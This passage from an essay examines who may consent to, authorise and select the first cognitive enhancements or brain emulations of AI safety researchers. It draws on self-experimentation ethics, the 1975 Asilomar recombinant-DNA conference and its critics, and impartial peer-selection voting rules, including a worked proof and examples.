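The Nuremberg Code, which came out of the trial of Nazi doctors in 1947, forbids experiments that researchers have reason to think will kill or disable someone, except "perhaps" those in which the physicians are also subjects. Pugh and colleagues describe the ethicist George Annas's explanation that American prosecutors needed a rule that would not also condemn their own country's military experiments, including the yellow fever work. Annas rejects the exception because a researcher's willingness to take part does not justify a life-threatening study. He seems right, since volunteering does not make brain injury any less likely.

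American federal regulations do not distinguish self-experimentation from other research on people, so universities generally apply the usual rules. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Investigators as Study Participants (Self-Experimentation)* (2005) requires staff to get approval from its ethics review board, partly because self-experimenters may overlook risks "in the excitement of generating new knowledge". The University of Houston's *Self-Experimentation* policy requires an investigator to sign a consent form even if she is the only subject.

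Review boards disagree about self-experimentation. Weisse wrote to some of them and found that a few might refuse to approve any self-experiment. But after the virologist Beata Halassy treated her own recurrent breast cancer with viruses grown in her laboratory, a board stated that her case report needed no review because it was self-experimentation. She struggled to find a journal that would publish the report, and she had been in remission for 45 months when it came out.

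*Severe experimental folate deficiency in a human subject* makes the case for doing without review. The paper, whose author was the only subject, argues that nobody could have applied pressure because no institution was involved. It also points out that the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research ethics, does not address self-experimentation.

Pugh and colleagues think society should usually leave self-experimenters alone if the experiment is private and endangers nobody else. Once it is published, they think it becomes science and should meet the standards of science. They extend the freedom to experiment privately only to people who use no institution's resources and have no help. Kennedy told Chapman, "I can do what I want in my own brain," but he needed a great deal of help because he could not operate on it himself. The twenty would also need a great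 deal of help.

A volunteer's consent means that cutting into her head isn't an assault, but it doesn't show that the surgeon is competent or that the implant is safe. Surgeons need a licence, and manufacturers need a regulator's permission to supply an experimental device. These rules also protect later patients, who could be injured by the same mistakes, so one volunteer can't waive them for everybody.

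People who handle the data also have duties to third parties. Gordon and Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, include privacy among the problems that enhancement implants raise. A detailed enough recording of a researcher's brain might reveal what her husband told her in confidence or what her employer is building, and she can't consent to that disclosure on their behalf.

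### Risks to other people, and pressure from them

Defenders of self-experimentation often appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The principle protects a volunteer's choice only while she alone bears the risk.

Sandberg's argument has a similar limit. He would rather leave decisions about bodies to individuals than to governments because a government's mistake affects all of society, while an individual's mistake mostly affects the individual. That is true of his own example, a person who wants green skin, but someone who joins a team that sets out to build a superintelligence could make mistakes that affect more people than most governments' mistakes do.

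A volunteer's consent means less if she would find it hard to refuse, even for risks to herself. Scientists usually work in teams, and Sandberg notes a worry that one person's self-experiment may push colleagues into danger. AI safety is a small field where many people are friends. A researcher who turned down a place might fear looking less committed, even if nobody said anything, and an employer could make this worse.

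Carrico, one of Sandberg's critics, argues that real consent requires trustworthy information and entitlements such as a guaranteed income and universal healthcare. A clinic can't create such entitlements, but it could promise lifelong care to anyone it injures and keep colleagues from learning who declined.

A researcher who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has little reason to worry about a side effect that would appear after twenty. If her forecast is wrong, her consent may leave her with an injury she would not otherwise have risked.

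Pugh and colleagues doubt that desperation or the hope of glory makes people incapable of choosing for themselves. Fear about AI probably doesn't either, so it would be wrong to disqualify volunteers for having it. But if everyone who explains the treatment to a safety researcher shares her forecast about AI, nobody is likely to question it, so at least one adviser should come from outside the field. A cancer patient, by comparison, can ask for a second opinion from a doctor who doesn't have cancer. The folate experimenter had no institution to answer to, but still saw a psychiatrist beforehand and was found competent to weigh the risks.

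The odds are also unknown, but the first volunteers can still consent if someone tells them that plainly. It is harder for them to change their minds later. Research subjects can normally leave a study at any time, but leaving would not undo 2,500 edits to their brain cells.

### Consenting for a copy

When a volunteer consents to having her brain scanned for emulation, most of the consequences fall on the emulation rather than on her. The emulation is a program that has her memories and, if it is conscious, can be bored, frightened or in pain.

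The scan itself poses a legal problem because the favoured method destroys the brain. Criminal law does not generally accept a victim's consent as a defence to killing, and countries that allow assisted dying usually restrict it to people who are seriously ill. A healthy researcher's consent would therefore not be enough to permit even this first step. Scanning her after a natural death would avoid this problem, and her consent would then be more like agreeing to donate her body to science.

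Running the copy is a separate act, and the operator can't use the volunteer's signature to overrule a copy that wants to stop, even if the copy remembers agreeing to the work. If the copy is the same person as the volunteer, it has kept her right to change her mind, and if it is a different person, it never agreed to anything.

The copy may also have trouble getting its refusal respected. An operator with a saved version could restart it from just before it refused, then reword the request until it agreed. Two copies of one researcher could disagree about whether to continue. A first upload that can't form new memories, a possibility raised in the 2023 dialogue, would forget being asked. If emulations run at 100 times human speed, as Wyeth imagines, a copy that asked to stop and got an answer a day later would have experienced a wait of more than three months.

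A copy that asks to stop might mean that it wants to give up alignment research but go on living, or that it wants the operator to pause or delete it. The volunteer can't know which it will prefer. Before the scan, she can leave instructions that limit how many copies anyone may run, require the operator to ask each one whether it wants to continue, and name an outsider to hear the answer. These instructions could restrain the operator, but the copy would still have to give its own consent.

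In discussing morphological freedom, Sandberg sets aside "pre-persons", for whom the idea of choice becomes problematic. A copy that nobody has switched on yet is arguably a pre-person, so morphological freedom gives the volunteer no clear right to decide for it.

### Advantages that nobody votes on

A defender of consent could reply that people often gain large advantages without asking anyone. Parents pay for tutors, and students win places at universities that change their lives. Sandberg mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who took amphetamine while solving problems for the last 25 years of his life. Other mathematicians had no say in this, and Sandberg observes that in mathematics nobody minds how a result was found as long as it is true and beautiful.

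This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that becoming cleverer in itself wrongs other people. If a treatment were safe and plentiful, a researcher who took it would wrong nobody merely by getting ahead, and it would be hard to justify banning the treatment while allowing private tutoring.

The comparison is weaker when places are scarce. Sandberg responds to worries about inequality by arguing that technology gets cheaper and spreads quickly, often within much less than a generation. He may be right, but the case for enhancing safety researchers first assumes that a few people with a head start can do something decisive. If they can, a lower price ten years later will not help everyone else much.

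Society also doesn't let people take any job they are able to do. A gifted student may study nuclear physics without anyone's permission, but she needs a licence to run a reactor. An enhanced researcher could likewise claim the right to think about alignment all day, but building a superintelligence is much more like running the reactor.

### What a volunteer can settle

A volunteer has nearly complete legal power to refuse the treatment but only partial power to permit it, because the surgeon and the manufacturer need permission of their own. She is competent to judge how much a risk matters to her, though perhaps not how large it is. She does badly on the other tests because she stands to gain a place, other people cannot remove her, she owes no public explanation for a medical choice, and she may be unable to reverse it. These weaknesses matter little if the choice affects only her own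 body.

The volunteer's consent is necessary, so she can veto the intervention. Her consent might even be enough for a mild drug she takes at home, but brain surgery and gene editing also need approval from someone who has checked the risks. If she agrees to be emulated, her consent covers at most the scan of her brain.

A volunteer's consent can't settle who should go first, because a cancer biologist may be just as willing to take the risk. A volunteer can take her name off the list of two hundred, but she has no right to one of the twenty places. She can also turn down any role the project offers. If she accepts one, her consent commits her to the work but gives her no authority over the people the work will affect.

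## What authority did the scientists at Asilomar have?

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from bacteria, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and Berg's student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the combined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a virologist, phoned Berg to object. Berg was outraged at first but eventually called the experiment off. In a recording used in the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), he says he would have taken the risk if he alone were exposed, but wondered whether he had any right to take it for the people around him.

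Berg could consent only for himself, and the same would be true of a volunteer for enhancement. Over the next four years he and his colleagues tried to settle the matter for their whole field, and in February 1975 they held a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. Scientists who want to govern themselves have cited it ever since, most prominently in debates over gene editing. People who work on AI risk have studied it too. Grace (2015) wrote *The Asilomar Conference*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, to look for lessons about AI.

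### From a phone call to a pause

By 1973 combining DNA had become much easier. That June, at a Gordon Conference (one of a series of informal scientific meetings), Herbert Boyer described how he and Stanley Cohen had spliced together two plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives a detailed account of what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

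Two researchers who had heard Boyer asked the conference chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss hazards. The next morning, within about half an hour, the participants still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. They also agreed to publish their letter.

The Academy, a private body that advises the US government, asked Singer who should lead the committee, and she suggested Berg. He picked six other scientists, including James Watson and David Baltimore, and they met for a day in April 1974. In July they asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two kinds of experiment. One would give a strain of bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that it lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also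 asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year.

Handler, the Academy's president, did not want the group's report to look like a private letter, so in late May the members agreed to become a formal Academy committee, more than a month after they had met. The list of signers was also partly negotiated. According to the writer John Lear, whom Fredrickson cites, Cohen had asked to join and Berg had turned him down. Cohen then worried that a group with no plasmid specialist would single out his field, and he threatened to write his own letter. Berg invited him to sign, and the report came out with eleven names.

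Grace found that scientists universally observed the pause. A French funding agency imposed a similar one through its grant reviews, but the eleven scientists who called for the pause relied mostly on the goodwill of colleagues in a field where nearly everyone knew everyone else.

Berg's committee needed very little authority to call for a pause. Anyone may ask other people to stop doing something dangerous, and a scientist who gives up her own experiment exposes nobody to its dangers. The pause delayed research that might help sick people, but the committee could call for it without claiming a right to command anyone. Deciding when to resume required more authority, because technicians and neighbours would then bear a risk that somebody else had judged acceptable.

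### Who came, and what they agreed not to discuss

Berg took suggestions for participants but decided the final list himself. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 people: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organizers invited people chosen by the session chairs, experts who could help assess the hazards, and people who were doing or considering recombinant DNA research, the work that the meeting might restrict.

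Four participants were lawyers: Alexander Capron, Roger Dworkin, Harold Green and Maxine Singer's husband, Daniel. In *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, Green remembered five nonscientists. Either count is less than 4% of the participants who were not journalists. The journalists had to promise to publish nothing until the conference ended. Nobody came from China or the Global South, as the zoologist and historian Cobb points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025). Philippe Kourilsky, who came from the Pasteur Institute in Paris, later regretted that there were no ecologists.

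The geneticist Jonathan Beckwith was not on the original list either. He belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. Pollack gave up his own place and suggested Beckwith, who declined because he did not want to be the only person there who wanted to stop the work altogether. Several of the group's members instead sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the research wisely on their own. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a larger part in the decision, and they compared the conference to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. The participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it.

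The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. This probably seemed sensible, because both topics were hard and countries had recently agreed a treaty against biological weapons. But the Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it.

Baltimore also ruled out commercial uses. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been furious to learn that Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Almost nobody else at the conference knew about the application. Cobb thinks that if a reporter had found out, the meeting would have looked like a way for scientists to get rich, and politicians would have taken over.

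### Three days of science and a night of drafting

Much of the conference consisted of ordinary scientific talks. During the breaks, Capron eavesdropped on people lining up to use the only payphone. They were mostly telling colleagues at home about new results. Although the meeting was about danger, he recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work."

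The Singers took Capron aside and asked him to shake the scientists up. On the third evening he told them that the group was "not competent" to set the ratio of risk to benefit, because society must decide how serious a risk is. Dworkin then explained that an accident could lead to a multi-million-dollar lawsuit, in which a jury of "experts in nothing" would have a large say. Fredrickson thinks the lawyers mainly made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish what they had started.

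That night the organizers wrote a draft. Its main idea was that the precautions for an experiment should match the estimated risk. In the version they published that June, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
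| Low | Combining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside a laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce a severe danger to people or ecosystems | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, thoroughly tested weak bacteria |

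Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, was largely responsible for the idea of using weakened bacteria. If an organism could live only in a laboratory, a spill would matter much less. Nobody had yet built one that everyone trusted, and Cohen complained that waiting for it was like waiting for the Messiah. Berg and colleagues also listed experiments that nobody should do yet at any level of containment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

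Nobody had measured most of these risks. Berg and colleagues called the first estimates "difficult and intuitive" and expected to revise them.

On the last morning, somebody asked whether the participants would vote on each paragraph. Berg preferred something less formal, but Brenner pushed for a test of opinion, and an overwhelming majority agreed that work should go ahead with safeguards. Arguments about details continued until the lunch bell. Berg then asked for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate. Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, voted yes, but later said this was because he had not had time to think the issues through.

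The organizers revised the text afterwards, using the votes and the letters participants sent in. The Academy approved it in May. Its president said that Berg's group had written only for specialists.

### How a show of hands became a rule

NIH's new advisory committee first met the day after the conference. It adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for all federally funded laboratories in the United States. NIH then drafted fuller guidelines, invited comments, and issued the final version in June 1976.

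The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, so a university that broke them could lose its grants. Other laboratories followed them voluntarily, and a drug company that took no federal money risked only its reputation by breaking them.

The scientists at Asilomar therefore had no legal power of their own. They were theoretical authorities, and NIH made their judgment binding only on those it funded. A funder may attach safety conditions to its grants, but that does not explain why a laboratory's neighbours should accept a level of risk approved by about 130 invited participants.

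Even the scientists' expertise was incomplete. They knew how to make recombinant organisms, but the danger depended on what an escaped organism would do. Anderson challenged the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Berg and colleagues partly agreed, conceding in their statement that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that the people who build recombinant DNA do not generally study this.

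### "And they were making it in private"

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings two months after the conference, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." A rule about how much risk a city's residents should face is a public decision, even if most of its text covers technical details such as air pressure. Those residents had no part in choosing who went to Asilomar, could not read the draft, and could not vote out the people who wrote it.

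In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the relationship between science and democracy, quote Kennedy and take his criticism further. They argue that the most important decision at Asilomar was the choice of question. The organizers asked how to keep dangerous organisms inside a laboratory, which molecular biologists could claim to answer. This excluded questions about whether the research should happen, who would own the results and what would happen when companies released modified organisms on purpose. If members of the public raised these questions later, scientists could reply that the public had misunderstood the science.

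On this view, inviting more people, such as farmers, would not have been enough, because the agenda would still have limited them to discussing containment measures such as air locks. Jasanoff and colleagues see the later conflict over genetically modified crops, with its boycotts, wrecked test plots and trade disputes, as the public reopening the subjects that Asilomar had closed.

This criticism applies closely to first access for safety researchers. If surgeons and alignment researchers met and asked only how to make the treatment safe enough, they would be discussing the intervention. They might well produce good rules on testing and aftercare, but they would take priority and role for granted, and other people have the most reason to object to those decisions.

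The scientists also had a stake in the outcome. They had built their careers on techniques they had agreed not to use, and most wanted to use them again. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes Baltimore telling an audience in 1974 that the coming conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he expected to be too restrictive. He added that scientists were stuck between their own interest and the public's. He was admirably frank, but frank people can still be biased, which is why there is a maxim against judging one's own cause.

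The biologists could instead have given evidence to a panel of people who did not do the research, and let it decide. One submission to a congressional hearing, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), distinguishes risks to researchers from risks to everyone else and states that "Those at risk must be involved in making the choice." Berg had made the same distinction in 1971, when only his own experiment was at issue.

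### Cambridge, Congress and the advisory committee

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the best-known place where other people claimed a say. Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that needed moderate containment. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, backed them. The city council held crowded hearings in June and July 1976, asked Harvard and MIT to put off the riskier work for three months, and later extended the pause.

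The city then appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a small group of residents and a forerunner of modern citizens' assemblies. Its members included a former mayor who sold heating oil, a structural engineer and a nun who worked in a hospital. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent about four months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions, such as more monitoring of the organisms. The next month, the council passed an ordinance that covered everyone in the city, including companies, which the NIH guidelines did not cover.

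The Cambridge board reached a similar conclusion to the scientists at Asilomar, but it had a far better right to do so. An elected council could accept or reject its advice, its members had no research to protect, and the resulting law applied to people who could vote the council out. The members lacked expertise at first, so they called in and cross-examined experts. They also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify a risk to the public unless informed citizens were willing to accept it.

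But the board had the same problem that Jasanoff and colleagues describe. The city had asked it only whether the experiments might harm public health in Cambridge, so questions about patents or human genetic engineering were outside its remit. The city limits also would not have contained an escaped organism, and people in Boston had no seat on the board.

Other cities held similar debates. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts that the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill, which the governor vetoed in the summer of 1977 after furious lobbying by biologists. One was Norton Zinder, a member of the committee that had called for the 1974 pause.

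Kennedy sponsored a bill to create a federal commission that would license and inspect laboratories. The commission could have fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile article published in Reason at the time. The administration's own bill would have required scientists to register every project before starting it, whether publicly or privately funded, according to *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*, written by a government patent lawyer. Either bill would have closed the gap in oversight of private firms.

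Neither bill became law. Kennedy's died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other. Scientists at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, had also concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ. This new evidence and the scientists' lobbying both weighed against the bills, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to their failure.

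Congress gave the Asilomar guidelines some support, though weak, when it did not overrule the scientists, since legislators had held hearings and knew what they were leaving in place. But a bill's failure because of a quarrel between chairmen is little evidence of what voters wanted, and Jasanoff and colleagues are right that the absence of a law does not show that the public trusted scientists.

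In 1978 the government enlarged NIH's advisory committee and added members to represent the public. The new members could question experts and see the reasons for a decision before it took effect, which nobody outside science had been able to do in 1975. Jasanoff and colleagues call this representation "token" and doubt that it changed policy. The committee was advisory, and by then it was mostly deciding how quickly to loosen rules that scientists had designed. NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially around the end of 1978.

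By 1977 the dispute left Berg little time for research. He wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", the magazine Distillations reports. Watson called the pause "a silly emotional response".

### The case for the organizers

Berg and his colleagues deserve credit for restraining themselves before anyone required it. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, read the 1974 report, stopped some of his own experiments and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memo that argued for tighter limits on some points, at a time when a scientist who delayed could miss an important discovery. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the scientists as publicly performing responsibility by announcing limits on themselves before outsiders could impose any.

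Baltimore's remark about avoiding the government suggests that the restraint was partly tactical. It was still worthwhile, because a dangerous experiment that nobody runs can't hurt anyone, whatever the motive. But this defends the pause much better than it defends the conference, which set the rules for resuming the research. Kennedy objected to those rules, and voluntarily stopping risky work does not give people the right to decide when everyone else must accept the risk.

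A second defence is that a wider meeting might have agreed on nothing. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, a critic of the meeting who served on the Cambridge board, listed ways to include health, environmental and workplace-safety groups, but admitted that the organizers might then have lost control of the issues. One of the few nonscientists at Asilomar brought many of its leaders back there 25 years later, along with historians, ethicists and officials. Their consensus, he writes in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), was that the original meeting had succeeded only because the organizers had limited the discussion to safety.

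In February 2025, about 300 people from six continents, including social scientists, activists, artists and members of Indigenous groups, met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. They discussed biological weapons, AI in biology, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and the public's role in these areas. They could not agree on a statement for any of these themes, so the organizers instead published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of the participants. Two of them, on the use of biotechnology in conservation, mainly set out the arguments on both sides.

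The 2025 meeting, though, had many more kinds of participant and many more subjects than the original. Cobb, who attended both the debates and a historical session with participants from 1975, notes that the first conference had one limited aim that a vote could settle. Cambridge is a better guide to which difference mattered. Its board of ordinary residents, who shared no profession, agreed unanimously because it had one question to answer. Unlike the scientists in 1975, it could also start from guidelines that NIH had already written. Still, its success suggests that the organizers could have kept the narrow question and let other people help answer it.

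Critics said again at the anniversary that asking a narrow question has drawbacks. Stevens and Newman complained that the 2025 programme, like the original, left out human genetic engineering, and that at least one critical scientist had been refused a place. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that self-regulation may win scientists public acquiescence and freedom for a while, but that it has produced "reactive distrust" in the end. *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) summarizes an editorial by Shobita Parthasarathy, who thinks the conference may have made it harder for scientists to take public concerns around the world seriously. These claims are difficult to test, because people might have distrusted genetic engineering anyway. But the fight in Cambridge began little more than a year after the scientists left Asilomar believing they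 had settled the matter.

Some scientists have come to agree partly with the critics. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that putting the experts in a room was completely appropriate in 1975, when very few people could do the work and they could more or less keep it under control. He now considers the stakes much higher and no longer thinks that researchers alone should decide.

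People outside the field are probably most convinced by the defence that nothing terrible happened. No engineered germ started an epidemic of cancer, and millions of people take insulin made by modified microbes. By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. Even the omission of biological weapons may have mattered less than it seems, since Baltimore has said that natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than engineered ones.

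Fredrickson, who admired the organizers, refuses to defend Asilomar by its good outcome. He thinks a fair judge should consider only what people knew in 1975, and so should ignore both the absence of disasters and the medical benefits. He is right, and the good outcome is weak evidence for Asilomar anyway. If the danger was never serious, the outcome supports Watson, who wanted no special rules, at least as much as it supports Berg. It also has no bearing on who should have decided, because a committee that risks other people's safety without asking them has done so even if no one is harmed.

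The organizers allowed for the possibility that they were wrong by setting the strictest precautions at the beginning and planning to loosen them as evidence came in. NIH could also change its guidelines at any time. A hurried vote by an unrepresentative group was easier to tolerate because somebody else could correct its mistakes. The first enhancement of a safety researcher, however, might be irreversible, in which case a later committee could correct a mistake only for later volunteers.

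## Could AI safety researchers select themselves?

Asilomar is a poor precedent for self-selection. The molecular biologists first gave something up by pausing their research in 1974, while AI safety researchers who chose one another for the clinic's twenty places would gain an ability that nobody else has, and probably a good deal of influence. Critics attacked the biologists' second step, in which they set the terms for resuming work they wanted to do, and self-selection would start at that step without the earlier sacrifice.

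A defender could reply that going first is mainly a burden. The earliest patients might suffer brain injuries, and a profession that offers its own members for a dangerous trial looks generous. This would be a good reply if the clinic had trouble finding volunteers, but two hundred researchers want the twenty places, so they evidently think the benefit is worth the risk. Taking that risk also wouldn't entitle them to the influence they gained afterwards.

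### Who belongs to the community

A medical board can decide who is a doctor and stop a bad one from practising. AI safety has no such body. Its researchers need no licence, nobody keeps a register of them, and no tribunal can expel them for misconduct, so anyone can call themselves a safety researcher.

A vote among AI safety researchers would require deciding who can vote. The electorate might be everyone with "safety" in their job title, everyone who has published on alignment, or everyone who posts regularly on LessWrong, and each group would probably elect different people. Many safety researchers also work for the AI developers whose products they are supposed to make safe. If job titles decided who could vote, a developer could gain votes by giving more of its employees safety titles.

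The members also disagree about what good safety work is. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also makes AIs more capable. If that is right, a productive alignment researcher may be shortening the time left to solve the problem, and enhancing her could make things worse. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* covers another claim, which Soares held with about 85% confidence and the writer doubted. They agreed on many premises and discussed the claim at length, but it remained one of the writer's two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. A panel of members could still rank applicants, but the ranking would depend heavily on who was on it.

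### What peers know

The best argument for self-selection is that researchers can judge each other's work better than outsiders can. A civil servant can count an applicant's papers, but she probably can't tell which paper contains the idea that other researchers are using, or which member of the team had it. Colleagues often can. Universities rely on this kind of peer judgment to hire professors, and journals rely on it to review papers.

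Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, model this advantage mathematically. An organizer wants to give one prize to a deserving candidate. She can't tell who is deserving, but all the candidates can, so she has to ask them.

Alignment fits this model only partly. The model assumes that candidates all know the truth about one another, but safety researchers dispute what counts as progress. The comparison with alchemists is also awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares, because if today's researchers can't tell whether they have found real knowledge, they can't reliably tell which of their colleagues has found it either. They can probably still recognize mathematical skill, honesty about mistakes and a habit of finishing things. A sensible clinic would want to know about these traits, which outsiders would find hard to judge.

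Peers know much less about what the treatment will do. The best researcher today might gain little from it or handle sudden power badly, and even colleagues who had worked with her for ten years would have had no chance to find out.

### Candidates who are unlike everyone else

Wei Dai raised a worry about unrepresentative candidates in the comments on Wyeth's post *A world of competing human emulations*. Wyeth had suggested choosing the first few batches of emulations carefully for philosophical competence, since some emulations might reason badly about their own values. Dai agreed that this would help but expected many people to oppose it. Philosophical competence is highly correlated with atheism, he said, so atheists would be greatly overrepresented among the first uploads.

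Experts are commonly unrepresentative of the people they serve. Surgeons are richer and better educated than their patients, but few patients mind, because a surgeon's religious views do not affect how she removes an appendix. The religion of the twenty enhanced researchers would hardly matter either if they only proved theorems that other people could check.

It would matter a great deal in the job Wyeth hopes to do, which is to become one of the early emulations and "shape the culture, regulations, technology" of the world that follows. A religious person has an obvious reason to object if nearly everyone shaping that world thinks her faith is a mistake. She doesn't need to show that the atheists are bad philosophers, and on Estlund's account her view would count even if she is wrong.

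To guard against a bad choice, Wyeth wants more than ten people uploaded once the technology has been well tested, so that if a few turn out to be "evil sociopaths", the others can band together and enforce norms. That might work against a lone sociopath, but it would work less well against a mistake that all of them made. People who chose one another from a small circle are likely to share some mistakes, and Wyeth's plan to bring many rationalists into the second batch would make shared mistakes more likely.

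### Voting for one another

Suppose the two hundred applicants elect the twenty from among themselves. Each may vote for as many of the others as she likes, and the twenty with the most votes win. But an applicant can improve her own chances by withholding votes from strong rivals.

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to prevent this. They call a voting rule impartial if a person's votes never affect her own chance of winning. Under such a rule, an applicant who cares only about her own place has no reason to lie.

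An impartial rule, under which applicants' votes can't affect their own results, can choose the applicant with fewer votes. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for one place and vote for each other. A rule that leaves nothing to chance must choose one of them, say Ana. If Ben then withdraws his vote, his own result can't change, so Ana still wins, even though she has no votes and Ben has one.

More places do not help. Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, proved that even with 199 places for 200 applicants, any impartial rule that leaves nothing to chance and fills every place can turn away the only person who received a vote. Their proof is short enough to follow with three applicants and two places:

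1. If nobody votes, somebody still has to lose. Call her Chloe.
2. Let Ana and Ben each decide whether to vote for Chloe, which gives four possible patterns of votes. A reasonable rule must choose Chloe in the three patterns where she has a vote, since nobody else has any.
3. Ana's own vote can't affect her result. So for each choice Ben makes, she wins in both of the matching patterns or in neither, and her total number of wins is even. So is Ben's.
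4. Across the four patterns, the wins add up to three plus two even numbers, which is odd. But two places in each of four patterns make eight wins, so no such rule can exist.

Alon and colleagues avoid this problem by using chance. They put each applicant into one of two groups at random and ignore all votes within a group. Each group gets half of the places, which go to its members with the most votes from the other group. An applicant's votes can only affect who wins in the other group, so the rule is impartial.

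Here is an invented example with six applicants and two places.

| Applicant | Votes for | Votes received |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Chloe, Dev | 0 |
| Ben | Chloe, Dev | 2 |
| Chloe | Ben | 4 |
| Dev | Chloe | 3 |
| Ema | Ben, Chloe | 0 |
| Finn | Dev | 0 |

A simple count elects Chloe, with four votes, and Dev, with three. But if Ben withdraws his vote for Dev, Ben and Dev tie on two votes each, and Ben has an even chance of a place instead of none.

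Now suppose the random draw puts Chloe, Dev and Ema in one group and Ana, Ben and Finn in the other. Dev has three votes from the second group and Chloe has two, so Dev wins a place. Ben has two votes from the first group and wins the other place. He could not have improved his own chances by voting differently. But Chloe, the most popular applicant, does not get a place, and the winners have five votes between them instead of seven.

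Other draws give better results. Averaged over all 64 ways of splitting these six people, with ties broken at random, the winners have about 5.5 votes. Alon and colleagues guarantee much less, an average of at least a quarter of the best possible total, because their guarantee covers even the worst pattern of votes. About half of the votes for the ideal winners are lost because the voter and candidate land in the same group. In the worst case, the ideal winners also all land in one group, and only half of them can get places. With many places, dividing people into more groups wastes fewer votes, and the guarantee approaches the full total.

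*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) gives a better method for filling a single place, the permutation rule. The rule calls the applicants in random order and keeps one provisional winner. It counts each new applicant's votes from people called earlier, excluding the provisional winner's vote. If she has at least as many votes as the provisional winner had on taking the lead, she takes over, and the displaced winner's vote is added to her count if it was for her.

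Suppose the order is Finn, Ana, Dev, Ben, Ema, Chloe. Finn starts with no votes, and Ana, who also has none, displaces him. Dev has Finn's vote, so he displaces Ana, and her vote then brings him to two. Ben and Ema have no votes from anyone called before them, so Dev keeps the lead. Chloe has votes from Ana, Ben and Ema and beats him by three to two. If Chloe had come first, she would have lost, because whoever came second would have tied with her at zero and displaced her.

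On average, the winner under the permutation rule has at least half as many votes as the most popular applicant. No impartial rule can guarantee more. When Ana and Ben vote for each other, one of them has at most an even chance of winning. If that person withdraws their vote, they become the only one who has received a vote, but because the rule is impartial, they still have at most an even chance.

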